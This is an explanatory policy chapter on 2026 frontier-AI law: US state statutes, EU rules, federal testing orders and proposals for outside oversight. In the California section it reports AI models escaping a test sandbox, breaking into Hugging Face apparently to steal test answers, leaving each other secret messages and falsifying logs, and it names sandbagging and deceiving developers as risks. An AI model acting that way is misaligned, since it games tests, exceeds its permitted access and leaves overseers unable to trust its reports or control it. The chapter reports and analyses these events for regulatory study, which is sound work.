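The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, copy much of the text of California's law. All three laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large developer is one that has trained such a model and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties, but only large developers can be fined for breaking them.

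| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starts** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but the framework and audits a year later |
| **Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Deadline if people are in imminent danger** | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| **Whistleblower protection** | For staff who deal with critical safety risks | None in the act | For staff who deal with critical safety risks |
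| **Independent audit** | None | None | Every year |
| **Registration with the state** | None | Every two years | Every year |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply but can miss a dangerous model. If a developer trains an equally capable model with less computing power, that model may fall outside all three laws. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

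The first two laws became weaker before they were final. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, an analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), recounts that after his veto Newsom set up a group of experts to propose a framework for regulating these models. The group recommended outside assessments, and an earlier draft of SB 53 required annual audits from 2030. The committee explained that an auditing industry needed time to grow before then. The final law does not require audits. A later California Legislature analysis lists other late changes, including a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections.

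New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments, which she signed in March 2026. The original version allowed fines of $10 million for a first offence and $30 million after that, as IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports. Both states cut their maximum fine by 90 percent. Some of this resulted from lobbying. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 was softened to overcome industry resistance. Its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents is the one Anthropic had unsuccessfully requested for SB 1047.

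New York created something closer to a regulator. An office in its Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and it may write further rules and consider extra reporting requirements. Developers fund the office, which partly answers the objection that governments cannot afford the necessary experts. They must file a statement with the office before operating a frontier model in the state, or face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The statement mostly covers ownership and contacts, so the requirement falls far short of the licence that Altman described to the Senate in 2023.

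The California and Illinois whistleblower rules meet part of what the "right to warn" letter asked for. A developer may not punish a safety employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if nobody has broken the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, update the person who complained every month and share the complaints with directors every quarter. But the rules cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, and they don't protect someone who goes to a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR.

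General whistleblower law can also protect other employees in California who report a developer for breaking its published framework, because breaking it is now illegal. SB 53 expressly preserves that protection.

### Illinois's audits

Illinois is the third state with such a law and the first to require an independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Most of the law takes effect in 2027, but the audits begin in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Every year, a large developer must hire an auditor who has expertise in frontier models and no financial interest in the company. The company pays the auditor but may not make the fee depend on the result.

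The auditor can see unredacted versions of documents that the company published in redacted form, although the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the framework or the other duties and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

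These audits should raise p, the chance that a breach will be detected, in the earlier condition for keeping a promise. But like the chemical industry's certificates, they cover procedures, so a company that carried out every test in a poor framework would pass. The company also chooses its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

### The first tests in California

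The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High threshold for hacking. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had left out safeguards that its own framework requires at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to prevent a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

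OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said, as it had in the safety report published with the model, that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work on its own for long periods. From its tests and the judgment of its internal experts, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability, though it admitted having no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for working independently, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the original wording was clear.

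The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No fine appears to have followed.

Under SB 53, a judge could overrule OpenAI's reading of its own framework, which would have been final before 2026. But the law also gives companies a reason to write vaguely. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI only because OpenAI had made a fairly specific promise, and a rival with a looser framework could have released the same model without any risk. Three months later OpenAI published the separate document for its legal duties, possibly to avoid more accusations like this one, although the timing is weak evidence of that.

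A more serious incident in July exposed a gap in the reporting rules. OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, and had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. The models ran in a computing environment cut off from the internet except for one service that fetched software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the answers to the test. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Altman that the attack had involved more than 17,000 actions, and that OpenAI did not realise its models were responsible until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and told the FBI (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

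OpenAI announced the incident itself, but California officials concluded that the company had not been required to report it. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is usually one in which someone has died or been injured, or a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The late changes to the bill had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that caused actual harm.

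One category of reportable incident requires no injury: a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The category excludes behaviour during a test "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED takes this to exclude OpenAI's test. That reading is open to dispute, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of its own staff. Later in August, METR reported that the models had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. A prosecutor could have used this evidence to argue that OpenAI had a duty to report, but would still have had to show the higher risk of catastrophe.

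New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped. According to Mission Local, OpenAI's leaders have since called for strengthening SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

Enforcing a framework takes technical staff as well as legal powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already adding in-house expertise through an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

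### The federal order against state AI laws

The Trump administration wants federal rules to displace state AI laws, which is called pre-emption. A president cannot repeal state laws by order, so the executive order President Trump signed on December 11, 2025, relies on other means. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some of the federal broadband funding of states whose laws the administration considers onerous, and directed federal agencies to look for ways to override those laws with their own rules.

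One of those agencies, the Federal Communications Commission, had already suggested in September that it might use its authority in this way. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). An agency can displace a state law only if Congress has given it power over the subject, and Congress passed the main communications laws long before frontier models existed.

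The order did not stop the states, and SB 53 remained in force. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois followed in July 2026. All 15 attorneys general who wrote to Altman that August were Republicans, so some state officials in the president's own party are also interested in acting against AI companies.

Companies reasonably complain about having to meet several sets of rules, though the three laws are similar enough that one framework could satisfy most of them. The states left room for a federal standard. California can let a company meet its duty to report incidents by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits. If Congress displaced the state laws without replacing them, safety frameworks would become voluntary again for companies that operate only in the United States.

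### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers directly, and following a code of practice is one way to meet those duties. Since August 2, 2025, anyone who offers a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Further duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties do not depend on the company's revenue.

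Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with comments from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. A company that signs can show that it obeys the Act by following the code, while others have to show it another way. Breaking the code is not itself an offence, but a signatory that does so loses its easiest way to show that it complies with the Act.

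Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act, so refusing the code freed it from much less than refusing the White House or Seoul commitments would have.

The safety chapter requires a framework much like those promised in Seoul, but specifies more of the content. A signatory must consider four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It must use outside evaluators unless it can show that a model is similar to one already proven safe or that it could not find anyone qualified. Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some injuries. The deadline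 for serious cybersecurity breaches is five days, and it would plausibly apply to an attack like the one on Hugging Face if the model involved were on sale in Europe.

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can therefore decide that a company's precautions are inadequate even if the company followed its own framework, which none of the three American laws allows.

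Enforcement may be so slow that a frontier model is obsolete before a case ends. The Commission opened its first formal investigation under another technology law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2023, against the social network X. It fined X €120 million two years later.

### What the fines amount to

For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer under the state laws, a $1 million fine equals 0.2 percent of that revenue, or about 17.5 hours' worth. The state maximum is fixed, so the fine is a smaller share of a larger company's revenue.

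The maximum European fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of annual revenue is about 11 days' revenue.

| Annual revenue | $1 million fine as a share of revenue | Time to earn $1 million | European maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$500 million** | 0.2% | 17.5 hours | €15 million |
| **$20 billion** | 0.005% | 26 minutes | $600 million |

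In the earlier example, Alder gained $400 million by breaking its promise and expected to lose $60 million through damage to its reputation. To deter Alder, the expected fine has to make up the remaining $340 million. Even if California were certain to detect the breach, a $1 million fine for one violation would raise Alder's expected loss to only $61 million, so Alder would still release the model early. A company with $20 billion in revenue and the same choice would face a European fine of up to $600 million. If it expected any fine to be the full amount, it would keep its promise once the chance of a fine reached 340 ÷ 600, or about 57 percent.

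The state figures could rise if a court found many violations in one case. None of the three laws defines what counts as a single violation, so nobody yet knows whether a company that ignores its framework for 100 days has committed one violation or 100. Deterring Alder would take 340 violations at the full California rate.

A lawsuit can also harm a company in ways other than a fine. The company may have to hand over internal documents, and some customers may be less willing to work with it. This would increase the reputational loss, R, which may matter more than the fine. The original maximum of $10 million would not have been enough to deter Alder either, so the cuts in California and New York mattered less than they seem to.

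### When a broken promise counts as deception

American law against deceptive business practices predates these statutes and applies to every company that sells something. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal version. Under its 1983 policy, the FTC must show that a company made a statement or omission likely to mislead, that a customer acting reasonably could have been misled, and that the statement or omission was material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

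A company faces the most legal risk if it says it tests every model for dangerous abilities and secretly does not, and much less if it changes a promise openly. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it announced the change, so customers could not easily claim that it misled them after that. Failing to keep a promise about the future does not by itself make the promise deceptive. The agency would normally need to show that the company had no intention or realistic means of keeping the promise, or that it continued to advertise the promise after breaking it.

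Another obstacle could be materiality, meaning whether a promise was likely to affect customers' decisions. OpenAI's promise of computing power for safety research was specific, but few people are likely to have subscribed to ChatGPT because of it. A hospital or bank that chose a model for its advertised security would be a more convincing victim.

The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deception. It obtains an order that forbids the conduct, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks the order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over alleged breaches of a 2012 privacy order. A company that breaks a safety pledge might therefore receive an order first and a large fine only years later.

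State attorneys general can often seek penalties immediately. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, accusing them of hiding ChatGPT's dangers from users, including children. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* says OpenAI ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By November, at least eight states had sued over harm to ChatGPT users.

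California's lawsuit of November 16 against OpenAI bears more directly on how a company develops its models. Bonta first investigated the Hugging Face attack, then widened the investigation to other security incidents, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He then sued under public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) and reports in other outlets mention no claim under SB 53.

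According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that they were escaping. In the complaint, he calls the company's safety and security promises deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that the company has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

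The state is also asking for $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The total depends largely on how the court counts violations. Bonta has referred to 80 known incidents, which would come to $200,000 if each were one violation. If a million customers had seen a misleading statement and the court counted each one as a violation, the maximum would be $2.5 billion. Californian courts have sometimes counted violations broadly. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

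The same laws could apply to the White House accord of September 2026, but only in part. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes the document as a "statement of principles" under which companies voluntarily hold themselves to "robust internal controls". Courts often treat such general language as a boast that no reasonable customer would rely on. A more specific claim would be easier to challenge, such as a signatory telling customers that an outside team had checked its controls when none had. The accord's voluntary status would be no defence, because the offence is the false statement, not the failure to honour the accord. In California, SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document the statement concerns.

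A day after the accord, an FTC official confirmed an industry-wide investigation into the dangers AI poses to consumers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*. The agency planned to demand information and testimony from the developers and from METR. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. If a signatory announced that it was leaving the accord, the FTC and the states would have little basis for a deception case.

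## May to August 2026: voluntary government testing before release

None of the three state laws lets officials test a model before its release. The federal government already did some testing by agreement with the companies, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. In the spring of 2026, part of the Trump administration came to believe, because of an Anthropic model, that this testing was not enough.

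In April Anthropic announced it was limiting access to Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit flaws in other people's software. The news alarmed officials in Washington, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. Anthropic shared the model with the government and with a few technology companies and financial institutions. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, notes that CAISI's experts did not necessarily have the classified information or the hacking expertise to judge such a model. The intelligence agencies wanted to take over testing from the Commerce Department, which wanted to keep it.

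Officials briefly considered making the tests compulsory. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's review of new medicines, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media. On May 19, officials briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller developer, Reflection AI, on a planned executive order. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) describes the order's review as voluntary.

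### Why Trump did not sign in May

The White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign the order on May 21. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of" the order and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

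News reports agree that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's AI adviser until March, called the president to object to the order. Staff were surprised because Sacks had attended briefings that week and indicated he would not oppose it.

Elon Musk's and Mark Zuckerberg's roles are less certain. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that both men, like Sacks, spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Semafor's sources said the three had persuaded the White House to call off the signing. But *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026) quotes Musk denying that he spoke to Trump before the decision, and Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. One of Axios' sources said Trump "just hates regulation", so he may not have needed much persuading.

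Sacks argued that a review would slow American companies down and help China catch up, and that a later administration could make a voluntary review compulsory. He had also said on his podcast that approvals before release were "solving a problem that didn't really exist", since companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. Anthropic had done so, but his argument depends on every developer with such a model making the same expensive choice.

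The argument about China is stronger. Ninety days is a long time in this industry, and a company that took part would release its models later than one that stayed out. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept this but think the delay is justified, given how much damage such models could do. They also warn that without a settled procedure, the government would improvise one under pressure after the first serious attack.

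OpenAI and Anthropic supported the draft. Anthropic had a practical reason to want a regular procedure because, according to press reports that Kahn cites, the White House had already stopped it from giving more companies access to Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but officials had not examined its wider release as closely.

### From the draft to the order

Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the order within two weeks. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration it could not put the matter off forever. Trump signed the order in private on June 2.

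Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints the May draft in full, so anyone can compare it with the signed text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026):

| | May draft | June order |
|---|---|---|
| **Must developers take part?** | No | No |
| **How long can the government have a model before its release to other partners?** | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
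| **Does the text authorise compulsory licensing?** | No, it expressly rules this out | No, in the same words |
| **Whom must the agencies consult at the Commerce Department?** | The head of its standards institute | The Secretary, through the head of the institute |

The May draft made its review voluntary, as did the order Trump signed, but some reports describe the draft's review as compulsory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* refers to its "90-day mandatory testing", and WIRED wrote that the draft would have required companies to provide access. The confusion probably comes from an earlier proposal. E&E News' *Trump’s big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* reported that the administration had floated a required review and then distanced itself from the idea earlier in May.

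Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said Sacks had secured the voluntary framework and the shorter review, and had pushed for the clause against licensing. The draft already contained that clause, so he cannot have won it after May 21. If the source is right about the rest, his most important success, keeping the tests voluntary, came before the cancelled ceremony.

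The cancellation itself achieved less. Companies had lobbied to cut the review from 90 days to 14, and the final period was 30 days, a cut of 60 days out of the 76 they wanted. Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, says in the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway." Sacks publicly praised the signed order.

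Developers delayed the order and shortened the review, but those who wanted no order failed to stop it. Other developers, security officials and part of Trump's own movement opposed them. More than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had urged him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll of Republican voters published by the Future of Life Institute, 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such a power, but the majority is large. The order gave those voters much less than they wanted, and it gave the companies most of the cut in review time they had requested.

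### How the testing works

The order sets out this procedure:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, create classified tests of how well a model can hack, and decide what result makes it a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
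3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include companies that run critical infrastructure, which could use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, although many news reports said they come before the public release. If Alder, the hypothetical developer, plans to give a model to some banks on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the government could have it from August 2, about 60 days before the public.

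The review need not delay a release by the full 30 days, since a developer could give officials access to the model while it finishes its own tests. But in August, officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Submitting later makes the tests more realistic, because late changes can alter how a model behaves, but it also makes a delay more likely.

If the tests go badly, officials can strengthen the government's defences and report any software flaws they find to a new Treasury-led clearinghouse that coordinates repairs. They can also ask the developer to delay the release, but the order gives them no power to require a delay or changes to the model. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute told Hürriyet Daily News that the order was a step in the right direction but that the government needed the power to block dangerous systems. The classified tests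 measure only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground if it was no better at hacking than its predecessors.

### The June export controls

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could stop a model without using the order. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about two models it had just released, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required an export licence before any foreign national could use them, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it turned both models off for everyone.

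The letter cited the risk that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the models, according to Reuters reporting relayed in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It added that the government and other testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards before the launch. Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in statute.

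The Wall Street Journal reported that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Amazon invests in Anthropic and builds competing models. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would not confirm the report to a House committee but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", as S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the government had assessed the risk itself. He also confirmed that the departments of State, Defense and Energy had not reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to.

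The legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

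On June 26 Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5, and on June 30 he lifted the controls on both models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on how it releases future models. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these promises, a sanction that was missing from the promises companies made at the White House in 2023.

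Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the procedure in the June order. This makes the procedure less voluntary than it looks on paper. In the earlier example, Alder would keep its promise to wait only if it expected to lose a further $340 million by breaking it. If Alder earned $20 billion a year, half of it from one model, an 18-day shutdown of that model would cost it about $493 million. The threat would therefore be enough once Alder saw about a 69 percent chance of a shutdown if it did not wait.

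But a threat encourages cooperation only if companies that cooperate are safer than those that don't. Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch and lost its product anyway. Officials might also use such powers for other purposes. Before the June order, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology said in Engadget's *Trump signs scaled-back AI cybersecurity order* that an opaque procedure could let an administration block a model for political reasons under the pretext of security. Earlier in 2026, the administration had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. Nothing in the public record shows that the June letter was retaliation for this, but such suspicions are hard to dispel when the letter is private and addressed to one company.

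Other developers cooperated that summer. On the day of Lutnick's partial exemption, one of Anthropic's competitors said it was releasing its new models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that officials also worked closely with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 came out on July 9, and that Google gave them early access to a cybersecurity model later that month.

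### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to turn its outline into a working framework. They met the August 1 deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On August 4, officials went through the framework with those companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). The White House decided not to publish the framework.

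The public knows about the framework only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, if they have "state-of-the-art" abilities and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies carry out the review. During the 30 days, the developer must keep the model in a highly secure environment, log everyone who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Limiting employees' access could be expensive for a company that uses its newest model to write code or do research, but it would also give outsiders some control over in-house use, which most other rules hardly address.

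An official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" documents just because they were unclassified. Others defended the secrecy, saying the framework concerned national security and was still changing. These reasons justify hiding the tests, which the June order classifies, better than hiding the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, made the same distinction in *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, also objected to a rulebook that only the companies could read.

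Secrecy makes it harder to hold developers or officials to account. Customers and journalists cannot check a developer's claim that it followed the federal framework, or tell whether officials treat rival companies alike. Smaller developers also have to guess whether a model they are building will qualify. Some that publish their models' weights worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, while others may benefit from avoiding the review. Officials said they might include open models later.

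The three companies that commented on the draft therefore had an advantage over competitors that had not seen it. The worry that incumbents will use rules against smaller rivals is more plausible here than it was with California's SB 1047, although the critics have not shown that any smaller company lost business.

Three days after the meeting, the advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the complete text in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). It then sued. In a declaration of September 1, Protect Democracy (2026) stated that none of the agencies in the lawsuit had ruled on its request for faster handling.

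## July to November 2026: designs for outside oversight

By the summer of 2026, the US government could test a frontier model before release only if the developer agreed. It could stop one only by stretching laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, as it did with Anthropic's models in June. Five proposals from that year would set up regular outside oversight. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each made one. Members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill, and Anthropic privately circulated another, which Politico published in October.

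### Amodei's federal agency

Until 2026, Anthropic mainly supported laws that make companies publish their safety plans and test results. In his June 10 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that the dangers are now clear enough to justify binding rules.

Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified outsider would have to test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The FAA is an awkward example because it left much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, but Amodei would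 keep the testing outside the AI company.

Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework alongside the essay. The framework would cover developers that use more than 10^25 operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each developer would regularly have to hire an independent evaluator, who could use the developer's most capable models, read its unredacted risk report and question its staff. The evaluator would then say in a published review whether it agreed with the company about the danger.

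The framework is less definite than the essay is about who could stop a model. In one version, an agency could fine the developer, forbid further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. In another, the agency would have to ask a court to take these steps. Anthropic suggests that the agency might be allowed to act only if the developer had skipped a required step or an evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophe, and never on its own opinion of the danger. That would make it harder for officials to punish a company they disliked, and it would make the choice of evaluator extremely important.

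### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a private standards body under federal oversight, much like FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The industry would provide most of the money, so that the body could afford good researchers and enough computing power for large tests.

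The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model, whichever country it came from and whether or not its weights were public. At first, developers would voluntarily hand them over up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

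Benchmarks would catch models trained with too little computing power to reach the state laws' thresholds. But a developer might train a model to do well on known tests. Hassabis wants the body to develop its own secret tests later, but accepts that it would begin by writing tests in consultation with the companies. Until it had its own, the companies would be helping to write the tests for their own models.

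### How FINRA works

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that oversees roughly 3,000 firms and more than 600,000 brokers. Almost any firm that trades securities for the public must join. FINRA writes rules, sets qualifying exams, inspects its members, and can fine a broker or ban one from the industry. Members fund it through fees.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must submit most new rules to the SEC, which invites public comment and can reject them. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, inspect FINRA, remove its officers or withdraw its registration. A broker who loses a disciplinary case can appeal inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. FINRA is therefore a form of co-regulation in which the private body provides most of the staff and money, but public authorities make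 the final decisions.

The SEC, which supervises FINRA, has thousands of employees and works under laws dating back to the 1930s. AI has no equivalent agency, so a standards body created now would have some or all of FINRA's powers but no comparable supervisor. Hassabis proposes "federal oversight" for the body but does not say who would provide it.

Funding would also be difficult, because an AI body might depend on five or six companies, whereas no single brokerage pays a large share of FINRA's budget. If five companies paid equally and one left during the voluntary stage, the body would lose 20 percent of its income. A compulsory fee collected by a public agency would fix this, but it would need a law.

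FINRA's record is also mixed. In 2009 a committee of its board examined why it had not caught Allen Stanford, who ran a fraud of about $7 billion. Between 2003 and 2005, several sources had given FINRA's predecessor credible warnings about Stanford's supposedly safe certificates of deposit, but its examiners failed to follow them up properly. The SEC had also been slow to act on warnings, so public supervision didn't make up for the private regulator's failure.

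American constitutional law may limit what a private oversight body could do in an emergency. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body may not exercise that much government power by itself. A private AI body that could ban a model immediately would probably face the same challenge. A legally safer design would let the body recommend a ban and have a government official impose it.

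### Altman's international forum

In the Financial Times on July 1, Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum on AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), government representatives, independent experts and others would set standards and assess what AI systems can do. The forum would also "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs". His examples include aviation safety rules and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

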